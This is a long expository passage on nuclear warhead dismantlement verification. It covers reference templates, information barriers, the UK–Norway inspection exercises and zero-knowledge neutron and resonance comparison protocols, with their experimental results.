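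These results are strong evidence that templates can distinguish one type of weapon from another, but weaker evidence that a template would detect a deliberate fake, since a dishonest host would design it to resemble one particular weapon. The American teams also knew that their reference items were genuine, which a foreign inspector would not know.

### When the reference item is a fake

Even a perfect detector would not solve the initialization problem. The 1997 report suggests that the host assemble a group of items it declares to be of one type and that the inspector choose three to five of them. The machine would check that their spectra are alike and do not come from empty containers, then store the average spectrum as the template. This guards against an odd item in an honest collection, but not against a collection made up entirely of dummies, because their spectra would also be alike.

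Drawing the reference items at random from deployed missiles gives better protection. If a host has put dummies in one-tenth of the positions on its missiles, the chance that three random draws are all dummies is only 1 in 1,000. In about 27% of cases the draws would include both dummies and real warheads, and the mismatch would alert the inspector. Kane and colleagues also suggest measuring many supposedly identical items at a storage site and deriving the template statistically, though this works only if fakes are a minority there.

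The START I arms control treaty set a partial precedent for the random draw. Each side could carry out up to ten inspections a year to count the warheads on individual missiles, and the inspectors chose the base and then the launcher, according to the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005). But the inspectors saw only covered objects on top of the missile. To make a template, the host would have to remove a warhead and take it to a detector, and the inspector would have to make sure nobody swapped it on the way.

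The draw also covers only weapons mounted on missiles, so tactical bombs and retired weapons in storage would need another source of trusted reference items. It provides no direct reference for the bare pits left after dismantlement. Missiles carry complete warheads, whose spectra differ from those of bare pits because the other materials absorb and scatter radiation. Inspectors could follow a randomly drawn warhead through dismantlement and measure its pit, but the laboratories were studying radiation signatures precisely to avoid such intrusive monitoring. Their report concludes that choosing trusted references for dismantled components needs more thought. It judges that the United States could probably accommodate a procedure for making the first templates but calls the matter "problematic" in Russia.

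### Guarding the stored template

Even a template made from a genuine warhead creates a lasting risk, because the inspector might copy it or the host might replace it. The laboratories proposed keeping the templates on removable disks in a tamper-proof store with two locks, so that neither side could enter alone. The two sides had already stored radiation detectors this way under the INF and START treaties, but a stolen detector, unlike a stolen template, would reveal nothing about a weapon's design. Dismantling an arsenal might also take many years, and the 1997 report lists the long storage of secret templates among the method's drawbacks.

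TRIS uses a digital signature to reduce the risk of substitution. The host and the inspector each supply a secret random number, and the red computer combines them into a private key. It signs the template with this key, which is lost when the power goes off. Neither side can reconstruct the key from its own number alone. The inspector keeps a matching public key, which can check the signature but cannot create one. At the next visit, the machine checks the signature before using the template, so the host cannot alter it unnoticed between visits.

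The signature proves only that the template has not changed since the machine signed it, so the inspector still has to trust that the machine signed the right measurement. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* identifies two weaknesses in the first model. The electronics that recorded the spectrum sat outside the protected case, and one internal chip contained data that the software check did not cover. Sandia completed a replacement in 2011, and *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a further version.

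Oak Ridge's instrument could avoid the need to store a warhead's measured pattern for long. Inspectors would measure the warhead before dismantlement, compare the pattern with the warhead's components some days later, and then destroy the record. This would link the components to the warhead but would not show that the warhead was genuine.

### A template on a punched card

*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes a five-step procedure that stores the template as holes in a card and gives the inspector only its hash.

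1. The host privately measures one of its own warheads and sorts the gamma rays into 12 energy bins.
2. The host punches the 12 counts into a card that holds 512 bits, each a hole or no hole. The counts take up 288 bits, the host fills another 208 as it likes, and the last 16 serve to detect reading errors.
3. In the inspector's presence, the machine reads the card and displays its hash, which the inspector writes down.
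4. The inspector chooses a reference item, perhaps directly from a missile. The machine measures it and compares it with the card. If they match, both sides accept the card and its hash as valid.
5. At each later inspection, the host brings the card and the inspector confirms that the machine displays the same hash. The machine then measures the next item and shows "pass" or "fail".

The inspector cannot work backwards from the hash to the counts, and the host cannot find a different card with the same hash. Without the 208 filler bits, an inspector might hash every plausible set of counts until one produced the right string. The host also has to commit to a card before the inspector chooses the reference item, so a false template made from a dummy should fail when the machine compares it with a real warhead.

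The comparison rule is a simpler version of the TRIS test. For each of 12 bins, the machine squares the difference between the measured and template counts and divides by the template count. It then adds up the results. With a limit of 30, random variation would make a genuine item fail about once in 1,000 measurements. Glaser and colleagues tested the rule on 100 repeated measurements of a 4.5 kg plutonium ball, and all passed comfortably. This shows that false alarms are rare when the same item is measured each time. Real warheads of one type differ in age and manufacture, which would raise the scores. The experiment also did not measure how well the machine rejects a fake.

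The host can also make part of the template public. It lays a mask with selected openings over the card, and the inspector sees the holes beneath them. One mask would show that each of the four highest-energy bins contains fewer than 4,096 counts without revealing the exact figures. To disclose more later, the host could cut a new mask and keep the same card and hash. TRIS does not allow this because its electronic signature covers the whole template.

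The card largely removes the need for joint guarding. The host can keep it in its own safe, and the inspector needs to keep only a 128-character string. The card is secret, but the host already protects the warhead it describes. The inspector must still trust the machine, which holds the secret counts while it works and could be rigged to display the correct hash for the wrong card. Glaser and colleagues argue that a simple card reader is easier to check than electronic storage, and they built their prototype around a 1970s processor for similar reasons. But they write that nobody has yet successfully authenticated an information barrier. A method that compared warheads without measuring the secret would avoid part of this problem.

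### Attributes and templates compared

| | Attributes | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to cheating | A dummy with enough weapon-grade plutonium may pass | A dummy must resemble a particular weapon, unless the reference item was fake |
| Stored secrets | None between visits | A secret measurement for each type |
| Types of item covered | Any design that has the agreed properties, without identifying its type | Only types with a trusted reference item |

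The choice between templates and attributes depends on whether the inspector can obtain a trustworthy reference item. For a large stock of one type of missile warhead, the inspector can obtain one by selecting a warhead at random. For an assortment of old tactical weapons, the inspector might have no trusted reference item and would have to use attributes.

Kane and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also combine the two methods, using quick attribute checks on some items and template comparisons to resolve doubtful results and deter cheating. Tewell lists attribute measurements as a possible way to establish a template. A fake reference item would then need enough weapon-grade plutonium to pass those measurements. For uranium weapons, either method would probably need a neutron source like the one in Oak Ridge's instrument.

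## The UK–Norway information barrier

Nuclear-armed states designed the early information barriers mainly for inspecting one another. In 2007 the United Kingdom began designing one with Norway, which has no nuclear weapons. The two countries wanted to find out how two parties can both rely on a machine that either could have altered. They also staged mock inspections to see how such a machine would fit into a working weapons site.

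### Why a non-nuclear state took part

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes five nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members never to acquire nuclear weapons. Article VI obliges all members to pursue nuclear disarmament. If only nuclear powers can check each other's disarmament, other countries have to trust their findings. At an NPT conference in 2005, Britain expressed interest in working with other governments on verification. In early 2007, staff from four Norwegian laboratories met the British defence ministry and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds Britain's warheads, to discuss a joint programme, according to the UK–Norway Initiative's *Research into the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2010). The Norwegians wanted to know how a country without nuclear weapons could add to confidence in a nuclear power's disarmament.

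The same treaty limited what the partners could tell each other. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping non-nuclear states make nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids non-nuclear states from seeking or receiving such help. A leaked warhead design could therefore put both Britain and Norway in breach, so Norway, as the inspector, also had a reason to want the barrier to work. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, calls the treaty the "stimulus and boundary" of the project.

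The partners kept real weapon data out of the work. For early tests they used cobalt-60, a common radioactive source, instead of plutonium, so both teams could discuss every technical problem freely, according to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*. In the first exercises, Norway played the nuclear power and the UK played the inspectors, so the British never had to answer questions about a weapon. These precautions protected both countries, but they also prevented the joint team from testing its device on a real warhead.

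### A simpler attribute machine

The device consists of a germanium detector and a lightweight, battery-powered box of electronics made from standard commercial parts. The box analyses the detector's signals, lights a green or red lamp, and then deletes everything it recorded. Its processor is a 16-megahertz, 8-bit chip of a kind popular with electronics hobbyists. A comparison in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) shows that most earlier barriers used the more complex processors of personal computers.

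A green lamp means that the object contains weapon-grade plutonium, which the partners define by a minimum ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. The Los Alamos machine and the AVNG used the same isotope test, but they also had neutron counters for estimating mass. The designers left out the mass estimate because it was the least reliable part of those measurements and omitting it kept the box simple. As a result, the lamp doesn't indicate how much plutonium the object contains.

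### From cobalt to plutonium

By 2009, AWE had built one prototype from the joint design in the UK, and two of the Norwegian laboratories had built another in Norway. Both tested only for cobalt-60, which is easier to measure than plutonium because it emits two strong gamma rays at well-separated energies, while plutonium's peaks overlap.

The team first measured plutonium in the autumn of 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, present. The UK–Norway Initiative's *Further Research into the Verification of Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (2015) reports that the samples weighed hundreds of grams each and covered a range of isotope ratios. The team then revised the analysis to improve its accuracy and tested the new version in 2014 on internationally recognized standard samples. It used the results to estimate how often the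 box would wrongly show green or red in a laboratory, but the paper does not give the rates.

Even a published error rate would not tell an inspector how to interpret a result in the field, because the chance of error depends on the item's true ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Suppose, with invented figures, that an item passes if its measured ratio is below 0.10, and that repeated measurements of an item vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.01. An item with a true ratio of 0.06 would wrongly fail about 3 times in 100,000, while one with a ratio of 0.095 would fail about 31 times in 100. A tester who knows what the item is can recognize these failures as errors, but an inspector who sees a red lamp cannot tell a borderline warhead from a dummy, and the host cannot settle the matter without disclosing the ratio. The team described interpreting results from unknown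 items as the remaining challenge.

Norwegian researchers later looked for weaknesses in the method. In *Investigating the method of UK–Norway initiative Information Barrier*, Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019) reanalysed plutonium data from the development work. They found a few discrepancies in how the software fits peaks, concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and studied whether other radioactive sources could spoil the result. In *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021) applied the method to used reactor fuel, which contains many other radioactive substances. The ratios agreed well with those from PC-FRAM, an established analysis program, but some differed, partly because of those other substances. A dishonest host might exploit this by placing an extra source beside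 the plutonium.

### Relying on a box the other side could have altered

A host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the lamp show green whenever it likes, as Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) points out. The partners responded mainly by designing the machine jointly. Together they specified which data it would collect, how it would analyse them and every detail of the hardware and software, so neither side had to learn how an unfamiliar machine worked before checking it for tampering.

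The partners also published the algorithm, the circuit diagrams and the software. Publishing them poses little risk to the host, because only the measurements are secret, and it lets people outside the design team find faults. The later Norwegian studies relied on the published algorithm. However, even if the published design is sound, the device in the inspection room may not follow it.

The designers divided the hardware into modules that the inspector could check. Before a measurement, the inspector could ask the host to replace any module and take the original away to examine it, a variation on the random selection of parts in American designs. After the measurement, the inspector could examine every module except the one that processed the data, because secrets might remain in it. A cheating host would most naturally hide a way to light the green lamp falsely in that same module, so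 the inspector had to settle any doubts about it before the measurement.

Software poses a similar problem, because people write programs in one form and the chip runs them in another. The team wrote the same analysis twice to compare the difficulty of checking each version:

- One version is in Ada, a high-level language that a reviewer can read fairly easily. A program called a compiler then translates it into the binary code that the chip runs. An inspector who approves the Ada text also has to be sure that the compiler added nothing.
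- The other version is in assembly language, in which each line corresponds closely to one instruction for the chip. An inspector can more easily match the binary code to the text, but the text is longer and its purpose is harder to follow.

The 2015 paper does not report which version was easier to authenticate.

Once both sides have checked the box, they need a chain of custody, meaning continuous assurance that nobody has opened or swapped it since. They might seal it, watch it or keep it in a store with two locks. The partners found both authentication and custody elaborate and time-consuming. They also concluded that the design alone cannot determine which checks are needed, because the opportunities for cheating depend on the inspection procedure. For instance, a box that spends a night in the host's building needs different protection from one that the inspector carries in that morning.

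*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* builds on the division of TRIS into red and black computers. It has the parties supply the hardware and its built-in software separately, presumably so that a cheater could not prepare both together.

Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that no existing barrier had ever satisfied both the host and the inspector at once.

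### Processors from the 1970s

Their own proposal was to use a processor old and simple enough for people to check in full. A modern processor has billions of transistors, far too many to inspect one by one. The 6502, which powered early home computers and arcade machines, has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed it, reconstructed its entire circuit and built a working copy out of separate transistors, so an inspector would have a reliable plan to compare the chip with.

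Kütt and Glaser add two arguments for old chips. A processor this weak leaves little room for hidden functions, and a manufacturer in the 1970s could hardly have planted a flaw to defeat a warhead detector that nobody had yet designed.

To show that the chip is powerful enough, they connected a sodium-iodide detector to an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, and wrote about 4,000 bytes of software. The machine uses templates instead of attributes. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the expected rate, and applies the same 12-bin comparison as the punched-card system. The "genuine" item in their trial was a cobalt-60 source, and the "fake" was the same source with a little caesium-137 added. Across 150 measurements of each, the two items' scores were clearly separate.

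The trial shows that a 1970s processor can do the calculation, but not that the machine would resist tampering by a host, because nobody tried to rig it. The two circuit cards that link the detector to the computer are also new designs, and one contains a commercial high-voltage module, although the researchers say discrete parts could replace it. Factories still make the 6502, so an inspector would have to confirm that a particular chip is old or that its circuit matches the original. Kütt and Glaser planned to study X-ray microscopy for this purpose. Until such a check exists, the argument from age depends on knowing where the chip came from, and so again on custody.

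### Torland and Luvania

Inspectors also have to get a trusted information barrier into the room where the warhead is. Managed access is the planning and procedures a host uses to let outsiders into a sensitive place while protecting its secrets. To practise it, the UK and Norway invented Torland, a nuclear power, and Luvania, a non-nuclear state. Torland had promised to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs and invited Luvania to follow one of them through the process. According to Hoibraten (2011), the partners considered following one warhead out of many the easiest case to begin with.

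With Norway playing Torland, the inspectors made a preparatory visit in 2008 and monitored the dismantlement in June 2009. The "bomb" contained a cobalt-60 source. Before work began, the inspectors swept the rooms with gamma and neutron monitors for hidden material. They then checked everything that went in or out, except for sealed containers declared to hold the weapon or its parts. They mixed glitter into glue on each seal and photographed the random pattern, so that nobody could replace the seal unnoticed. Both information-barrier prototypes worked. However, Torland supplied all the equipment used inside the secure area, and the exercise did not include authenticating it. The exercise therefore tested the inspection routine, but not whether Luvania had reason to trust the information barrier's result.

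The partners felt that the Norwegian buildings had been too relaxed a setting to be realistic, so they held the December 2010 exercise at an AWE site, in an area not used for real dismantlement. Britain played Torland. The planners told the hosts to put security first, to act as if they were new to inspections and to respond to requests without volunteering anything. The UK–Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification* describes the first day's negotiations.

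| Luvania's request | Torland's response | Consequence for the inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Plans of the building | Refused, because the layout was part of the site's security | They could not identify routes by which someone might remove material |
| The container's construction | Refused, because the container helped protect the weapon | They could not judge how it would affect a detector or whether the seals would work |
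| Background radiation readings | Deferred, because readings might reveal other operations | They could not rule out a nearby source that would affect the result |
| A trial of seals on the container | Allowed, but with seals that Torland supplied and applied | They had to check a random sample of the seals elsewhere |

Without the first three items, the inspectors could not plan a meaningful measurement. A thick container wall might absorb enough gamma rays to make the lamp show red for a genuine weapon, and a radiation source behind the next wall might help produce a false green. The information barrier would have hidden the readings that could have alerted them to either problem. The inspectors could not determine whether the host could fool the detector, and they left without a suitable inspection strategy.

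The visit on the second day added practical difficulties. Torland allowed only four inspectors inside at a time, for at most 75 minutes, citing explosives and radiation safety. The inspectors had assumed that the clock would start in the room with the container, but Torland started it at the entrance to the building, so changing into protective clothing used up much of the time. After a random choice between two sets of seals, the inspectors took one set away to dismantle, and the hosts carried the other in a clear plastic bag so that both sides could watch it. But both sides lost sight of the bag at some points on the way to the container, so the tests on the first set no longer gave assurance about the seals on the container.

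Luvania formally achieved the aims of its visit, but with low confidence in the findings. The planners had deliberately made the host difficult, so the exercise shows how secrecy can weaken an inspection, not how often real hosts would behave this way. Torland had withheld the building plans and details of the container's construction for reasons of physical security, not because they revealed how to build a bomb. As a partial remedy, the 2015 paper proposes that treaty partners exchange some information of this kind, keep it from the public and let the host change its security arrangements to compensate. It also advises them to agree on procedures in writing before an inspection, so that it does not depend on the host's mood.

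### How easily confidence was lost

Britain also worked with the United States under very different rules, because a 1958 agreement lets the two countries exchange classified nuclear weapons information. They could therefore test equipment on real warheads without risking a security breach if a barrier failed. A joint report by the British and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American warhead stockpile, describes the first 15 years of this work (NNSA 2017). In a 2008 exercise, a physicist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did by hand what an information barrier does, much like the imaginary inspector in Brookhaven's 1988 proposal.

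The programme had already shown that the way people answer questions affects whether others believe them. When British visitors toured Pantex in 2006, the staff gave scripted replies to avoid revealing secrets. At first the visitors wondered whether they were talking to real plant workers and became more confident only as they received more information.

*Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes the largest exercise, which ran from 2010 to 2011. Britain played the host country, Avalonia, and the United States played the monitoring country, Tachonia. After 18 months of preparation, the monitors watched the dismantlement of a realistic mock weapon, containing real fissile material and simulated explosives, in a working British nuclear facility. Cameras, seals and radiation detectors formed a "room within a room" around the work to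 catch anyone who tried to remove or exchange material.

The two teams argued over who was entitled to check the equipment. According to Hauck and Russell's account, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists post *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the monitors regarded authentication as their own business and did not expect to justify their tests. The hosts wanted an equal part in it because a badly performed check could lead to a false finding that they had broken the treaty. The monitors found the hosts' questions controlling and refused to answer them, so the hosts began to doubt that the monitors were sincere about cooperating.

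The UK and Norway were close allies playing invented countries, with no warheads at stake. Their quarrel also had a technical cause. NNSA lists among the lessons of the exercise that certification and authentication interfere with each other, because whenever one side opens the device to check it, the other side's earlier check is no longer valid. Joint design can reduce the number of surprises, but the parties still have to agree on who handles the device, in what order and under whose observation.

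### Trust and confidence

After the Torland exercises, the UK–Norway partners began to ask what inspectors mean when they report "high confidence". They adopted a distinction from researchers at King's College London, in which confidence is a judgement based on evidence and trust is a positive expectation about another party's motives. A government that deeply distrusts its partner may still be confident of catching it cheating, and one that trusts its partner may have little such confidence. The partners concluded that a verification regime has to produce high confidence regardless of the level of trust.

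The 2015 paper warns that inspectors may mistake trust in people for confidence in the process as they become more familiar with their hosts. This complicates the comparison between the friendly exercises in Norway and the adversarial one in Britain. A helpful host provides more information, which justifies greater confidence, but also creates goodwill, which can raise confidence without justifying it. The exercises cannot show how much each contributed to the inspectors' confidence, and the site, the roles and the hosts' instructions all changed at the same time.

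To study the question more systematically, the partners and King's College London ran verification exercises for students from countries including Egypt, Russia, South Africa and the United States. The organizers controlled the technical information and the human factors, and used questionnaires, interviews and observation to track how the students reached their conclusions. The organizers had run eight of these exercises by late 2016, according to Reistad.

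In 2015 the partners stressed that the device was a research tool for learning how to build joint confidence in equipment, and that several factors would make it difficult to use in a real inspection. They had begun by looking for specific technical solutions, but came to believe that whether verification is possible at all depends on the treaty's purpose and on how much information the host will release. In their view, a regime should combine many elements that may each be weak alone, and an information barrier would be one of them. Its lamp would mean little to inspectors who knew as little about the building and the container as Luvania's inspectors did.

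## Zero-knowledge comparison of warheads

An information barrier measures the secret and then hides it, so both sides have to trust the electronics that do the hiding. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012), in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, proposed comparing two warheads without recording the secret. Their method is based on the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else.

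### Two bags of marbles

The 2012 paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine of the pairs and counts the marbles in them. If all nine match, the tenth probably matches too, because a single unequal pair would escape his check only one time in ten. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts again. If each bag held 40 marbles and each bucket already held 7,312, Bob finds 7,352 in both. He knows the bags were equal but cannot work out the 40, because he never saw the 7,312.

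A zero-knowledge proof must succeed when the claim is true (completeness), fail with high probability when the claim is false (soundness), and reveal nothing else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser define "nothing else" for physical objects in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. A proof is perfectly zero-knowledge if the inspector's observations follow the same probability distribution for every object that satisfies the claim. The inspector could then have generated equally informative data by random sampling, without measuring the object. Since no two manufactured warheads are exactly alike, they also define a weaker, statistical version, in which the distributions may differ by too little for anyone to notice.

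### The 2014 protocol

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014) describes a simpler scheme that compares neutron radiographs, which are images made with neutrons instead of X-rays. A generator fires fast neutrons, with an energy of 14 million electronvolts (MeV), at a warhead, and detectors behind the warhead count those that get through. Fewer neutrons pass through thick or dense parts, so the counts form an image of the weapon's interior, which the host has to keep secret.

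Let N be the number of neutrons a detector would record with nothing in the way, and T the number it records behind the reference item. Both sides know N, but T is secret and varies from detector to detector. The comparison has four steps.

1. In private, the host preloads two arrays of detectors. Each detector receives N − T counts, so the array holds a negative of the reference item's image.
2. The inspector chooses at random which array goes behind the reference item and which goes behind the item under test.
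3. The host exposes both items to the neutron source, while each side monitors the source with its own instrument.
4. Both sides read the detectors. A genuine item has added T counts to the N − T already there, so every detector shows about N and the image is flat.

Either side could rig electronics, so the detectors have to store a count without them. The Princeton group chose bubble detectors, which are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet may boil into a visible bubble that stays in the gel. Bubbles from separate exposures therefore add up, and a camera can count them. High pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets, so the inspector can ask to have a used detector cleared and exposed again to confirm that it works.

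### Why the total reveals nothing

Neutrons strike detectors at random, so repeated exposures give slightly different counts. A count with mean m follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of counting exactly k is e^(−m) m^k / k! and the standard deviation is √m. The host makes the preload by exposing the bare detectors to neutrons, which gives a Poisson count with mean N − T. The exposure behind a genuine item adds an independent Poisson count with mean T.

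The total is k if the preload contributed some number j and the exposure contributed the remaining k − j. Adding up the probabilities for every j from 0 to k gives:

P(k) = Σ [e^(−(N−T)) (N−T)^j / j!] × [e^(−T) T^(k−j) / (k−j)!]

The two exponentials multiply to e^(−N). By the binomial theorem, the remaining terms add up to ((N−T) + T)^k / k!, which is N^k / k!. So:

P(k) = e^(−N) N^k / k!

This is a Poisson distribution with mean N, whatever the value of T. The inspector already knew N and could have simulated the same readings on a home computer, so they learn nothing new about the design from the measurement.

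The scatter of the readings matters as much as their average. Suppose N is 5,000, T is 2,000, and the host preloads exactly 3,000 bubbles each time instead of a random number around 3,000. The average total is still 5,000, but only the exposure varies, so the total has a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45, instead of √5,000, or about 71. After a few dozen readings, the inspector would notice that the scatter was too small and could use it to estimate T.

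### How small a substitution shows

The same noise limits what the inspector can detect. At N = 5,000 it is about 71 counts, or 1.4%, so a deviation of three standard deviations is about 212 counts. In the group's later experiment, 2.54 cm of steel stopped 44% of the neutrons. If half the neutrons reach a detector, a host would have to remove about 3.6 mm of steel in front of it to raise its count by 212. Smaller changes can be detected if they cover many detectors. The combined noise of 25 detectors is only five times that of one, so 42 extra counts in each would reach three standard deviations. Removing about 0.7 mm of steel in front of them would produce that increase. Raising N to 20,000 would halve the relative noise but take four times as long.

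In their Los Alamos talk *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser and Goldston (2015) showed simulations of a test object with tungsten rings. In one, the host had replaced the tungsten with lead. In another, the host had removed 543 g of tungsten, 7% of the total, from part of the outer ring. The 2014 paper reports that such calculations show a high degree of discrimination.

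Fast neutrons are much worse at distinguishing isotopes, so a host might replace weapon-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium of the same shape. To detect this, the Princeton group proposes repeating the comparison with neutrons of about 0.3 MeV, which readily split plutonium-239 but rarely plutonium-240. Detectors that respond only above 0.5 MeV record the faster neutrons released by fission but not the beam itself. Glaser and Goldston simulated this test on an 8 cm plutonium ball, reducing its plutonium-239 content from 93.7% to 81.2%.

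### A host that cheats on the preload

Suppose the item under test is a dummy. If the host loads both arrays with the negative of the real warhead, the dummy always produces an uneven image. The host's best plan is to load one array for the real warhead and the other for the dummy, but the inspector chooses at random which array to use with each item. Half the time, each item gets the array loaded for it and the host goes undetected. Otherwise both images are uneven. If the parties repeat the test with fresh arrays, the host's chance of going undetected falls to (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, after five tests and 1 in 1,024 after ten.

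Testing many items at once saves time. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) calculate the odds that a host escapes detection when some items in a group that includes the reference are dummies. With one dummy among ten items, the host escapes a single round 1 time in 10, because the inspector has to give the one false preload to the dummy. With five dummies, the inspector could distribute the five false preloads in 252 ways, and the host escapes in only one of them. With nine dummies, the odds return to 1 in 10, because the host escapes if its one honest preload goes to the reference item. These figures assume that the detectors catch every mismatch. If they miss 10% of mismatches, the chance of escape with one or nine dummies rises to 19%.

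The host could also load every array with an image halfway between the warhead and the dummy. Each item would then differ from the image by half as much as the warhead differs from the dummy, but this would happen in every test, so repeated tests would reveal it.

A host that cheats also loses its protection. T disappears only when the preload matches the item. Otherwise, the inspector sees the difference between two secret images. Philippe, Barak and Glaser point out that a host hiding one fake among 25 items would have a 96% chance of being caught and revealing design information.

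### The 2016 experiment

Philippe and colleagues tested the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. An arrangement of 2-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood stood in for the warhead. Behind it was a row of seven bubble detectors, about 110 cm from a 14 MeV neutron source. The team limited each full-strength exposure to about 120 bubbles per detector, because at higher numbers too many bubbles block one another from view in the photographs. They therefore repeated each test ten times and added the results, which gave an N of 1,191.

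They scored each object with the same kind of squared-deviation test that the punched-card system used, summed over the seven detectors. A genuine item should score about 7.

| Object under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine item would score at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Same arrangement as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Mirror image of the reference | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed (two tests) | 133 and 88 | At most 3 in 10¹⁶ |
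| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The method easily detected a missing or extra cube. The evidence against the aluminium substitute was much weaker, and a limit strict enough to reject it would also reject about one in 77 genuine items. More bubbles or repeated tests would distinguish the substitute from genuine items.

The genuine item's counts varied around N about as much as the team predicted, which suggests that the noise calculation works with real detectors. But the variance was more than twice the ideal value of N, partly because the host's radiograph of the reference item contained random errors. Those errors pass into every preload, and their size depends on T, so they could reveal information over many inspections. The host can reduce them by averaging many radiographs beforehand.

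The experiment used one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. All the detectors carried the reference item's preload, so the experiment tested the measurement but not the inspector's random choice.

### Resonance lines and a secret foil

In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed using nuclear resonance fluorescence to distinguish isotopes. In this process, a nucleus absorbs gamma rays at specific energies and then emits gamma rays of its own. Each isotope has a different set of these energies, which identifies it.

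The host sends a beam of gamma rays with many energies through the warhead. Uranium-238 in the warhead absorbs some of the rays at energies characteristic of that isotope, and the rest of the beam hits a foil that also contains uranium-238. The foil absorbs and re-emits the remaining rays at those energies. Lead shielding blocks radiation from the warhead, so the detectors measure only the gamma rays from the foil. The more uranium-238 the warhead contains, the weaker the foil's emission at those energies.

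The host chooses the foil and keeps its thickness secret. Suppose the inspector measures a line of 100 counts. The foil might give 200 counts in the full beam, with the warhead letting half of those rays through, or it might give 400, with the warhead letting a quarter through. The inspector cannot tell which, but if the same foil gives 100 counts for the reference item and 130 for the next one, the items differ. The two sides can jointly guard the foil between measurements so that nobody changes it.

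Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, tested the method on depleted uranium plates between layers of plastic, which stood in for explosive. In the fakes they replaced the uranium with lead of nearly the same mass per unit area, which an ordinary radiograph would probably not have detected. With an alarm set at three standard deviations, the results were:

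| Object | Difference from the reference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Same uranium object, measured the next day | 1.7 |
| All uranium replaced with lead (three tests) | 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7 |
| Half the uranium replaced with lead | 4.6 |

Each object took about an hour to measure. Real warheads are thicker, and the lines of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are two to five times weaker, so the same equipment would need far more time. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could detect a lead substitute in 15 to 20 minutes per viewing angle for a model uranium warhead, and in about five hours for the hardest plutonium model. They did not test a fake with the right isotopes in the wrong shape, but they propose measuring at several random angles to detect one.

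They also acknowledge that the method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the foil's whole spectrum. Several lines from one isotope give several equations, and an inspector who made some simplifying assumptions might solve them for the warhead's thickness. To prevent this, the host could put plates of warhead materials, in secret amounts, in front of the warhead, so that the inspector could calculate only the combined thickness.

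MIT later replaced the gamma rays with neutrons. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) reported a first experiment with a method that responds to both isotopes and geometry. Nuclei also have resonances for slow neutrons, and because slower neutrons take longer to reach a detector, their arrival time shows their energy. But recording every arrival time again produces a detailed spectrum, which the host would have to check for secrets.

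*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a secret foil with a circuit that counts only in agreed time windows. One window, 54 to 58 microseconds after each neutron pulse, covers a uranium-235 resonance. A second window, 95 to 105 microseconds after the pulse, covers no resonance and corrects for materials that absorb neutrons of all energies. The inspector sees the two counts and compares their ratio. Behind a foil of partly enriched uranium, a plate of highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 and a plate of depleted uranium gave 0.482, a difference of six standard deviations.

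The circuit has about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, and no software, whereas the Apple IIe's processor still ran a program. Raw detector pulses pass through only 15 of the parts. But Kowitt and colleagues have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, its power supply or the neutron generator, and they have yet to test plutonium or a fake that differs only in shape. They compared nearly pure uranium-235 with uranium that contains hardly any, which are easy to tell apart.

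### Sandia's imaging method

Another approach, from Sandia, uses the neutrons that warheads emit on their own. *Warhead confirmation techniques and considerations* (Brubaker, 2019) describes CONFIDANTE, a system that places the two items on opposite sides of a neutron detector. With one item present, the count rate rises and falls as the apparatus rotates, in a pattern that contains information about the item's shape. With identical items on both sides, the rise from one cancels the fall from the other, so the detector records a constant rate with Poisson noise.

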